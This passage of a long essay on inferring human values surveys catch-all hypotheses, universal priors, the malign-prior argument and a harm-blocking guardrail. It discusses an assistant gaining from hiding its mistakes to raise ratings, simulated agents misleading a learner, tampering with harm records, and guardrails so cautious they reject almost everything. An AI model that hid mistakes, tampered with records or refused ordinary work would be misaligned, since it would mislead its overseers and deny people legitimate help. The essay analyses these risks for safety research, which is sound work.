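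Using a neural network also lowered the reward earned with some demonstrators. Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning program that assumed near-optimal behaviour. For the five biased but noise-free demonstrators, the program earned 95.3% of the maximum reward on average, compared with 86.5% for the network that had learned their biases from known rewards. For two of the noisy demonstrators, however, the program earned less than 9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need a middle ground between flexible methods and built-in knowledge of human biases.

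### When a known bias helps

A learner can infer more about people's values when they have a bias it understands than when they are perfectly rational. Suppose one traveller values the fast train by 1 more than the slow one, and another by 3 more. If both are rational, they always take the fast train, and the learner cannot tell them apart. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take it 73% and 95% of the time, so the learner can infer how strongly each prefers it from how often they mistakenly take the slow one.

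Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely. They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so a learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. A learner that knew how far ahead she planned could gain about as much information as it would from narrowing four possibilities to two.

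The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, the resulting beliefs could be worse than the prior. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong. These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact planner also ignored biases but performed well. One likely reason is that Chan and colleagues scored the probability given to the true reward function, which penalizes confident errors heavily, while Shah and colleagues scored the decisions. In a grid, a machine can make good decisions if it finds the best square, even if it is wrong about all the others.

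### Choosing what to observe

Varied environments remove some of the ambiguity. Even with a known rational planner, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish r from

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and Φ any bounded function of the state. The extra terms add a bonus in each state and subtract it at the next step, so they cancel over time and leave every choice unchanged. If actions start to lead to different states, the terms no longer cancel, and different actions can be best under r and r′. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that sufficiently different environments can guarantee a reward function that transfers to new environments, even if they do not identify it completely.

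Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. The learner first tries each available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations where it expects to learn most about the rewards it is still unsure of. This needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The main guarantees assume an optimal expert whose level of randomness the learner knows. If the expert falls short of optimal, the error bound grows in proportion to the shortfall, so the learner still needs a model of the expert's mistakes even when it chooses environments well.

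*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies bias in users who update their beliefs correctly on distorted experiences. If the distortion is fixed, a biased user in one environment can act exactly like an unbiased user in another, however long they are observed. For instance, someone who plays down every bad night in a poor hotel may behave like an accurate guest in a better one. If the distortion depends on what the user already believes, as in confirmation bias, a series of outcomes with no reward can expose it. The proof assumes a specified form of bias, so it does not contradict Mindermann and Armstrong.

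### Wider classes and greater ambiguity

Let P be the set of planners that a learner considers. The reward functions that fit a policy π are then

C(P) = { R : p(R) = π for some p in P }

Adding planners to P can only enlarge this set or leave it unchanged. A small P may exclude the true reward function, but allowing every planner rules out no reward function at all. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone can fully eliminate either misspecification or ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They also prove that a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit, such as "take the simplest", cannot guarantee the right answer. If two people with different values behave identically, the rule gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

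Considering more kinds of planner is still worthwhile, up to a point. An assistant that considers only rational planners is certain that the traveller wants fast trains when she uses her phone. If it also considers that she may just take the first option listed, it becomes unsure and has a reason to ask. If it considers every possible planner, asking no longer helps, because her answer is also behaviour, and some planners would have her say "no" to a fast train she wants. The assistant can learn from her answer only if it already assumes something about how her answers relate to her values.

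## Reserving probability for hypotheses no one has thought of

A learner can reserve some probability for the possibility that every hypothesis on its list is false, for example because the designer did not think of the right planner or features. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. Including it lets evidence lower the total probability of the listed hypotheses, which is impossible when their probabilities must add up to one.

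### A hypothesis without a likelihood

To update the probability of the catch-all by Bayes' rule, you need the probability of the evidence if none of the stated hypotheses is true. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, argues that nobody can supply this number, because the catch-all covers every theory that scientists have not yet conceived. Some of those theories would make the evidence certain, but to find how probable it is under all of them taken together, one would have to guess the future history of science.

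The prior of the catch-all hypothesis is also hard to set. Salmon reports Shimony's view that science has proved difficult enough to justify giving stated theories low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, add that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior.

Salmon's solution is to compare only the stated theories:

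P(T₁ | d) / P(T₂ | d) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(d | T₁) / P(d | T₂)]

The catch-all affects only the total probability of the evidence, which is the same for both theories and cancels in the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Salmon (1990) argues in *The Appraisal of Theories* that omitting the catch-all loses nothing, because it is not a genuine theory and so never competes with genuine theories.

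However, this ratio cannot show that both theories are bad. Salmon describes a puzzle that the optician David Brewster raised in 1831. A gas can block light of one exact wavelength while letting through light of almost the same wavelength. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain this, and Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong. The ratio may be all a physicist needs to decide which theory to work on, but a booking assistant that has to act on its beliefs also needs to know whether either hypothesis is any good.

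In a discussion among statisticians reprinted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), George Barnard argued that probabilities conditional on the stated hypotheses are not enough. Dennis Lindley called this a red herring, saying that if someone thought of a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that doing so would be inconsistent. Bartlett was right in that Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of zero, so Lindley's policy needs a second rule for adding hypotheses.

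### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that the true theory is often missing from scientists' lists. The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have ruled out its rivals.
2. This method is reliable only if they have considered all the serious rivals.
3. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of rivals that their evidence supported about equally well, and that later scientists accepted.
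4. Present scientists are probably no better at thinking of every rival.

Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has conceived, so we should not believe these theories.

Much of the debate is about how Stanford's argument relates to the pessimistic induction, the older argument that present theories will fail because past ones did. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report Juha Saatsi's objection that Stanford's induction is not really new. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes it as a historical argument of the same form, combined with the claim that evidence does not settle which theory is true. If so, realists can give the familiar answer that new theories often keep the successful parts of old ones.

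In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi argues that Stanford's inductive argument for antirealism undermines itself. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their own positions, so by a parallel induction, we should not believe Stanford's antirealism either.

These objections concern whether we should believe our best theories. The case for a catch-all requires only that the list may well be incomplete, and none of the objections refutes this weaker claim. The argument does not apply directly to value inference, though, because its evidence comes from fundamental science. Nobody in 1831 could have told Brewster about quantum mechanics, but a traveller who wants quiet usually knows that they do, even if the assistant's designer never thought of that preference.

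### A catch-all for the booking assistant

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example gives "values speed" and "values price" a prior of 49.5% each and leaves 1% for a catch-all. The designer has to invent a likelihood for the catch-all. A simple choice is to assume that the traveller takes the fast train with some fixed probability s, and that all values of s are equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence with 60 fast trains in 100 journeys is then

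∫ s⁶⁰ (1 − s)⁴⁰ ds = 60! × 40! / 101!

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This is about 4,300 times the probability of the same sequence under "values speed". Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 49.5 gives odds of about 86 to 1 for the catch-all.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After 60 fast trains in 100 | After 80 fast trains in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values speed | 49.5% | 1.1% | 99.8% |
| Values price | 49.5% | 0.0002% | About 0% |
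| Catch-all | 1% | 98.9% | 0.2% |

The last column describes a traveller who matches "values speed". The catch-all does little harm in her case, and its probability falls. For the quiet-seeker, who takes the fast train 60% of the time, the catch-all becomes more probable than "values speed" after about 55 journeys.

This invented catch-all is much narrower than "none of the above" because it assumes that every journey is independent, with the same chance of a fast train. Someone who always takes the fast train from Monday to Thursday and the slow one on Friday would look like a speed-seeker, despite the regular pattern. Wenmackers and Romeijn want a catch-all broad enough to cover even cases where independence fails, but it is harder to assign a likelihood to a broader catch-all. Even then, no catch-all based on predictions can help when a wrong objective predicts well, as when a misleading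 page leads a money-saver to take the fast train 80% of the time.

### The value of an unknown objective

After 60 fast trains in 100, the assistant knows that its list has probably failed, but it still has to book a flight. Compared with the stopover, the direct flight is worth 10 if the traveller values speed and −8 if she values price. If u is its value under the catch-all, its expected value is

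0.011 × 10 − 0.000002 × 8 + 0.989u ≈ 0.11 + 0.989u

The catch-all doesn't specify what the traveller wants, so u and the expected value are both undefined. The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a theory that assigns utility to consequences nobody can yet imagine. It derives these utilities from a decision maker's choices, so it can describe how cautious someone already is. A designer would still have to decide whose caution the machine should copy.

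| Value of the direct flight under the catch-all | After 60 fast trains in 100 | After 80 fast trains in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Books direct | Books direct |
| −100 | Books the stopover | Books direct |
| −1,000,000 | Books the stopover | Books the stopover |
| 9 or −9, equally likely, and asking costs 0.5 | Asks | Books direct |

Giving the catch-all a neutral value of 0 leads to the same booking as ignoring it. It also weakens the assistant's reason to ask, even though the assistant is 98.9% sure that it doesn't understand her. The expected gain from asking comes only from the chance that she values price, and it falls from about 0.0013 without a catch-all to about 0.000015 with one.

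A very low value makes the assistant cautious only if the designer picks an action to treat as safe. If the stopover received the same penalty as the direct flight, the two penalties would cancel. The size of the penalty also matters a great deal. At −100, the 1% prior is just enough to make the assistant choose the stopover before it has seen any journeys, though it soon learns to book direct for a speed-seeker. At −1,000,000, it would need to see about four million journeys by a typical speed-seeker before booking her a direct flight. Because the catch-all includes shares close to 80%, its probability falls only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of journeys.

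The last row of the table makes the assistant defer to the traveller when no hypothesis on its list fits. The average value under the catch-all is again 0, but the actual value could be much higher or lower, so an answer is useful. Asking raises the expected value from 0.11 to about 4.1, after subtracting the penalty for asking. For the speed-seeker, an answer is worth only about 0.009, so the assistant doesn't ask her.

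Asking the traveller seems the best option, although it relies on her answering accurately and teaches the assistant very little. Without a hypothesis about why she wants a particular flight, the assistant cannot apply her answer to a hotel or a train, so it will have to keep asking until someone suggests an objective that explains her choices.

### Making room for a new hypothesis

Suppose a designer now suggests the hypothesis "values quiet", which predicts the fast train 60% of the time. Shaving off, a method John Earman described for adding a new hypothesis, gives it some of the catch-all's probability and leaves the probabilities of the older hypotheses unchanged.

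Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Earman had two reservations. Each new theory gets a smaller share of probability than the last, and the method does not fit revolutions that introduce radically new kinds of theory. If each new theory took half of what remained of a 1% catch-all, the tenth would start with about 0.001%. That might not matter much here, because if the tenth were "values quiet", it would typically need about 100 journeys to become as probable as "values speed". The delay would be far longer for objectives that make similar predictions.

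Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism avoids the shrinking shares by giving the catch-all an unspecified probability τ. The stated hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ, and the unknown quantities cancel when the learner compares two stated hypotheses. The learner gives a new hypothesis a prior retroactively, then works out how well it explains the old evidence.

In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which favours "careless" over "careful" by 3.2 million to 1. But five positives are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated and always test positive. With equal priors, the same five tests favour this new hypothesis over "careless" by 3,125 to 1. Adding it does not change the relative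 odds of "careless" and "careful".

All her conclusions are therefore conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses, a limitation Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. They also acknowledge that Earman's worry about shrinking shares applies again once τ has a value. A machine that maximises expected value under a catch-all must give τ a value, so it cannot use their answer to Earman.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a similar rule for people who become aware of new possibilities. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that someone already had in mind, then

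P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P⁺ is the person's belief after the discovery. The old possibilities give up probability in proportion to what they had. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø explain that attitudes to risk stay fixed too. The rule doesn't say how much probability the new possibility should receive.

The table shows the priors after each method adds "values quiet". The 10% and the equal weights are chosen for illustration.

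| Method | Speed | Price | Quiet | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaving off half of the catch-all | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Open-minded Bayesianism, equal weights | (1 − τ)/3 | (1 − τ)/3 | (1 − τ)/3 | τ |
| Reverse Bayesianism, 10% for quiet | 45% | 45% | 10% | None |

All three keep speed and price equally likely. After 60 fast trains in 100, the odds of quiet over speed are about 350, 35,000 and 7,800 to 1 respectively. With shaving off, quiet has a probability of 89% and the catch-all has 11%, so the assistant still has some reason to ask. Under reverse Bayesianism, the assistant is over 99.9% certain that she values quiet.

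Such certainty is suspicious because the designer may have chosen the 60% prediction after seeing the data. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule loses the usual guarantee that a learner's forecasts will merge with the truth. An endless supply of false hypotheses, each tailored to past evidence, can keep misleading the learner. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for old evidence. This is much safer when hypotheses are easy to invent, but the inspector would have to test more dishes. If "contaminated strips" started at one third, one more positive result would favour it over "careless" by only 2.5 to 1.

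### When a new idea changes an old comparison

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rational people who become aware of new possibilities need not keep the old ratios between the probabilities of their hypotheses. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you suspect an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had never considered. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. In another example, you are wondering whether a foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when you realise that its language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner prefers films with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

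The same thing can happen with values. Suppose the assistant puts the odds at 6,200 to 1 that the traveller values speed over price, and then learns that some booking pages show fast trains first. It assigns a 10% chance that she uses such a page, where a money-saver would take the fast train 60% of the time and a speed-seeker 90%. The same 100 journeys now favour price over speed by about 3,900 to 1. If the assistant had applied reverse Bayesianism to its current beliefs about what she values, it would have kept the old odds despite the discovery.

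A defender could reply that "values price and chooses carefully" is the old hypothesis, while "values price but uses a misleading page" is a new one. On this reading, the odds between speed and the old hypothesis have not changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar reply, that the propositions have changed, and find it ad hoc. The defender's reply also makes the rule less useful here, because the assistant's bookings depend on what the traveller values, regardless of how she chose her trains. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to related counterexamples by separating two steps. People first revise their picture of what is possible and then extend their beliefs to it, so a rule for the second step needs a theory of the first.

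Steele and Stefánsson think the ratios should stay fixed when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing the old ones. That seems right, but it means a designer cannot apply the rule automatically. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that people can make sense of a catch-all, since "everything else" seems to require a complete set of possibilities that nobody can describe. The booking assistant's catch-all avoids this problem only because it covers a narrow set of choice frequencies.

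### Hypotheses proposed by language models

None of these rules specifies where "values quiet" comes from. It could come from the traveller or from a language model trained on what people write about trains. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games so that the machine keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language, and the set of goals can grow or shrink during a conversation. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a person's spoken or written corrections to determine which features matter, and demonstrations to determine their weights.

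Other systems generate hypotheses before or while observing someone act. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model writes 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences, and the system updates their probabilities as the person acts. *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model propose a few hypotheses about each unobserved mental state and estimate the likelihoods. An error in the language model's assumptions about people could then affect both the hypothesis class and the observation model.

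*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) comes closest to a learner that responds when all its hypotheses fail. It checks its predictions and gives a language model details of the errors. The language model suggests new hypotheses or changes to old ones, and the system calculates how well each explains the data and keeps the best. However, it learns how an environment responds to actions and does not infer what another agent wants. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) applies a similar loop to objectives. A language model suggests new objectives based on informative examples and the objectives found so far. The system selects the best candidate and then tests it separately.

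Early results suggest that statistical checks improve on a language model's unaided guesses. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare pairs of items and give reasons, and a statistical choice model combines these reasons into a list of features. This method recovered features significantly better than asking a language model directly, even GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The features also predicted as accurately as established methods, with less redundancy. But in the controlled experiment, language models both wrote the cover letters and compared them, so it is less clear how well the method would find what matters to a particular person.

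Without a catch-all hypothesis, a system that redistributes all the probability among its current proposals again becomes certain that the truth is among them. A language model can also easily produce explanations for data it has already seen, so the system should still test those explanations on new choices.

A language model might also suggest several hypotheses that fit the traveller's journeys equally well, for example that she wants quiet or that she enjoys the view from the fast line. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) maintains several hypotheses at once and uses their probabilities to choose the most informative question. For this traveller, a good question would be whether she would still take the fast train if it were noisy.

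## Broad and universal priors over objectives

A catch-all can only signal that the list of hypotheses has failed, and someone still has to suggest what to add. A designer could instead start with a class so broad that it already contains anything a person might suggest. In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a prior this broad for prediction, which gives positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

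### Solomonoff's prior and its guarantee

A hypothesis here is a program that gives probabilities for the next observation, based on the observations so far. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis ν, written K(ν), is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The universal prior gives ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner predicts with the weighted average

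ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

where x is any sequence of observations and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Let μ be the true process. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for μ:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

This property is called dominance, and it means that the prior contains a grain of truth for every computable process at once. Taking logarithms shows that a learner who predicts with ξ instead of μ can expect to lose at most K(μ) ln 2 in total log-likelihood. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses this to limit the total prediction error:

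Σ E[hₜ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

Here hₜ is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's forecast of observation t and the true probabilities, and the sum runs over all future time. If the shortest program for a traveller's behaviour is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most 693, however long she travels. If she chooses between two trains by a fixed rule, the learner's best guess is wrong at most 1,000 times.

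The case for this prior is strong. Its hypothesis class excludes only processes that no computer could simulate, and Hutter notes that finding such a physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, a basic assumption of computer science. No other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by more than a constant. The class also never needs new hypotheses, so the learner doesn't have to decide how much credit a hypothesis added late should get for old evidence.

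The universal prior can also confirm exact rules. Suppose a traveller has taken the fast train on all of her first 100 journeys. A learner with a uniform prior over her share of fast trains gives zero probability to the rule "she always takes it", however many journeys it observes. Hutter shows that if half the prior weight had been on this rule, its probability would now be 101/102. The universal prior puts some weight on every share that a program can compute, including the share of exactly 0.65 that the broad learner in the discussion of merging ruled out.

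### From predicting choices to inferring values

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that applies similar breadth to objectives. A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions, and it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

The outer sum runs over the histories h of actions and observations that could follow, and the inner sum runs over the utility functions U in the pool. Dewey offered this as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises the rewards it observes. The pool could contain every computable utility function, with shorter ones weighted more heavily. But the agent can learn an unknown utility function only if its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function.

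The prediction guarantee holds only under that condition. Solomonoff's prior can supply P(h | a), the forecast of what will happen, and the bound limits the errors in that forecast. The bound does not cover P(U | h), because a history contains journeys and ratings but not the values behind them. To infer those values from a history, the learner needs an observation model. If that model is wrong, a broader pool may not help. In the example of the money-saver and the misleading page, a pool of every computable utility function includes one that assigns value to fast trains only when she books on that page. This function fits her clicks perfectly, and an assistant that treats clicks as deliberate choices has no reason to reject it.

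The learner could try to infer the observation model too, but Mindermann and Armstrong's argument about simplicity suggests that favouring short programs would not separate her values from her biases. It could instead find the program that best predicts her behaviour and read her values from it, but this requires a rule for locating values in a program. One program might score each train on speed and quietness and pick the train with the higher score, while another might simulate her nerve cells. Both could make the same predictions, but the rule "take whatever quantity the program maximises" gives an answer only for the first. The universal prior ranks programs by their length and predictions, neither of which shows how to interpret them.

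Designers could avoid the problem by making value observable, for example by having the agent maximise the traveller's rating after each trip. The bound would then cover the learner's forecasts of her ratings. But the agent would again be a reinforcement learner, and it would gain from anything that raised her ratings, including hiding its mistakes from her.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Putting a compiler in front of a program lets it run on another universal machine, so K changes by at most the compiler's length. The prediction bound therefore still holds when the machine changes, but with a different constant. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make the bound arbitrarily large. A 1,000-bit compiler could add 693 to the total error, which is negligible over an infinite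 sequence but could spoil the predictions for every journey a real traveller makes.

The problem is worse for an agent that acts. AIXI is a theoretical agent that has a universal prior over environments and maximises its expected future reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed two universal priors under which AIXI behaves absurdly.

Under the "indifference prior", AIXI believes its actions make no difference. Suppose only rewards in the first m steps count, and AIXI has two possible actions, 0 and 1. The reference machine treats the first m bits of every program as a mask, and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the actions that reach the environment are uniformly random whatever the agent does, and every policy has the same expected reward.

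The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary routine. It gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever after any departure. While the agent conforms, this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary universal prior, so its posterior probability never falls. With rewards between 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter's construction assigns this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where the designer of the prior chooses the small number ε. The agent then estimates the value of departing from the routine to be at most ε/(1 + ε).

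Suppose ε is 0.01, and a booking assistant's routine is to always book the stopover without asking. The routine earns 0.3 on average, and direct flights would earn 0.9. The assistant values any departure from this routine at less than 0.01, so it never tries a direct flight and never learns that direct flights earn more. It never asks the traveller either, because asking would also depart from the routine.

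The dogmatic machine is almost as good for prediction as the ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which adds about 5 to the bound on total error. A prior that predicts very well can therefore still be useless for deciding what to do.

Leike and Hutter call both machines unnatural, and no designer would choose one on purpose, but it is unclear what would make a machine natural. One suggestion is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine, which still requires someone to choose the standard. This rule also might not exclude a dogmatic prior, since a routine as simple as "do nothing" takes few bits to describe. An earlier attempt averaged over machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the average it needed does not exist.

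An agent can do better by exploring more. Leike and Hutter describe one, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine because it keeps trying actions that look suboptimal under its beliefs. It tries some of them even when it assigns a high probability to their being harmful or dangerous, which is hardly acceptable in a machine that is supposed to defer to people.

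### Approximations that a computer can run

No program can compute the universal prior. Programs can approach its probabilities from below, but they cannot compute how close they are. Sterkenburg (2026) uses a generalised form of an argument by Hilary Putnam to argue that Solomonoff's approach fails to meet its own aims for computability. Given any computable forecasting method, a program can run the method and always output the digit to which it assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, so any computable learner must fail on some computable sequences.

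A practical version has to leave some programs out. In the discussion of Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter suggests including only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time. The usual bound then holds relative to every program within these limits. Another commenter objects that a time limit would usually exclude our universe, because simulating it would take far too long. The first replies that scientists also rely on quick approximations, and that they only want a computable method that predicts well.

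Restricting a universal prior to fast programs works well for prediction, but not for value inference. If the full account of how a traveller's values lead to her choices takes too long to run, the true process is no longer in the hypothesis class. The approximation then loses realizability, which was the main reason for using a universal prior. The learner's beliefs move towards whichever fast program is closest to the true process in KL divergence. The bound compares the learner only with other fast programs, and the one that predicts best may have no part that corresponds to her values.

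### Hypotheses that contain manipulative agents

Paul Christiano raised a stranger objection, which is that the universal prior may favour hypotheses controlled by agents who want to mislead the learner. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and Wyeth both restate the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few rules, shows how little code can produce complicated behaviour.
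2. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and gains control of large resources.
3. Its members work out that learners in other universes use something like the universal prior to make important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They therefore arrange for part of their universe to reproduce the data that such a learner sees. Their predictions are accurate until an important moment, when they change them.

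The evolution and the plotting in this hypothesis follow from its simple laws, so they don't lengthen the program or lower its prior weight. The hypothesis that describes our universe directly is longer than it looks, because it has to specify both the laws of our universe and which data to output, such as the signal from one camera on one planet. The agents in the simulated universe look only for data that feed into important decisions, which may narrow the search using fewer bits.

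Suppose, for illustration, that the honest program has 400 bits and the manipulative one 350. The odds then favour manipulation by 2^50 to 1, and they don't change as long as both programs predict accurately. This is consistent with the bound on total error, which limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. Each time the learner gives the true outcome a probability of one half or less, and the honest program predicts it with certainty, the honest program's posterior probability at least doubles. The manipulative program can therefore cause at most about fifty such mistakes. Fifty bad train bookings would be a nuisance, but a single mistake could be disastrous if the decision were irreversible.

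Wyeth used to reject the argument on the grounds that a learner who reasons correctly should take such possibilities as seriously as they deserve. Wyeth changed position because Solomonoff's learner does not expect to be part of the world it predicts. People know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is inside it, probably running on a brain or a computer. The universal prior does not include this assumption, so it is surprising under that prior for the learner's data to come from a robot's camera. A universe full of agents who seek out decision makers would help to explain why they do.

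Wyeth still has many doubts. The argument requires the simulated universe to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for a huge number of simulations. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that because the universal prior is uncomputable, no agent inside a computable universe can use it or simulate anyone who does. Such agents could still reason about it approximately, but their plans would be less precise. They also cannot see which part of their universe the program outputs, so they may not know where to put a misleading message.

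The manipulators should also lose credibility over time, as important moments pass without interference. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai replies that they could stop each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from the learner's latest data. This would keep the total weight of the simulations from falling. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", which seems reasonable because the argument that it is malign requires many conditions. Nobody has calculated the program lengths on which that argument depends.

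One of these defences fails for value inference. A program that manipulates forecasts must eventually make a false one, and it then loses probability. But a program that misrepresents the traveller's values can make the same predictions as an accurate program about every observation and differ only in what it implies she wants, so no evidence would ever count against it. An accidental error in how a program represents her values would be just as hard to detect, so the problem doesn't require simulated universes or deliberate manipulation.

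### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

A learner with a broad prior can act on the most pessimistic of its plausible theories instead of its average belief. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts that the action is likely to cause harm. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that member's.

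Let P(τ | D) be the posterior probability of theory τ given data D, and let H(τ) be the probability of harm that τ gives to an action. Find the theory τ̃ for which P(τ | D) × H(τ) is largest. Bengio and colleagues proved that if the observations are independent draws from one process, then after enough of them

H(τ*) ≤ H(τ̃)

where τ* is the true theory. Enough data make τ* the most probable theory. From then on, τ̃ has at least as large a product as τ* but no more posterior probability, so its estimate of harm must be at least as high. The theorem does not say how much data is enough.

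An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its own actions affect what it sees. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior probability, then the true theory has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never leaving this set. As long as the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

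They tested this in a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion, which ended the game. α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, to give 95% confidence that the true theory is kept, so a theory with a tiny share of the probability can be enough to get an action rejected. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, since the guardrail rejected few actions. Intermediate values did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging the theories' estimates of harm.

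Every result requires the true theory to have positive prior probability. A universal prior meets this requirement by covering a very broad class of theories, but α must shrink along with the true theory's probability. If that theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, α has to be below 0.05 × 2^(−1,000). For almost any action, some theory in the set would then predict harm, so the machine would do nothing. A narrower class allows a useful guardrail but may omit the true theory. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

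When the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, their result on how beliefs converge still holds if the theories with the smallest KL divergence replace the true one. The guardrail then reflects what those theories imply about harm, which can be far from the truth, as it was for the robot that fitted a single Gaussian to the value of its bookings.

A broad set of theories does help guard against tampering with records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so the data don't change their prior odds. If the recording fails, the data will favour the theory about records. Bengio and colleagues note that with a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories at least until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm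 under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The same approach could protect a traveller whose ratings an assistant might manipulate, if the assistant starts with a hypothesis that separates her ratings from her wellbeing.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems which estimate such risks without pursuing goals of their own. The 2024 paper had already described some of the difficulties. Finding the most cautious plausible theory requires a search every time the machine considers an action, and a neural network that estimates the probabilities will make errors that an agent might learn to exploit. Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial explanations of what could go wrong, which might remove the need for a prior that includes a correct model of everything.

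### Language models as priors over values

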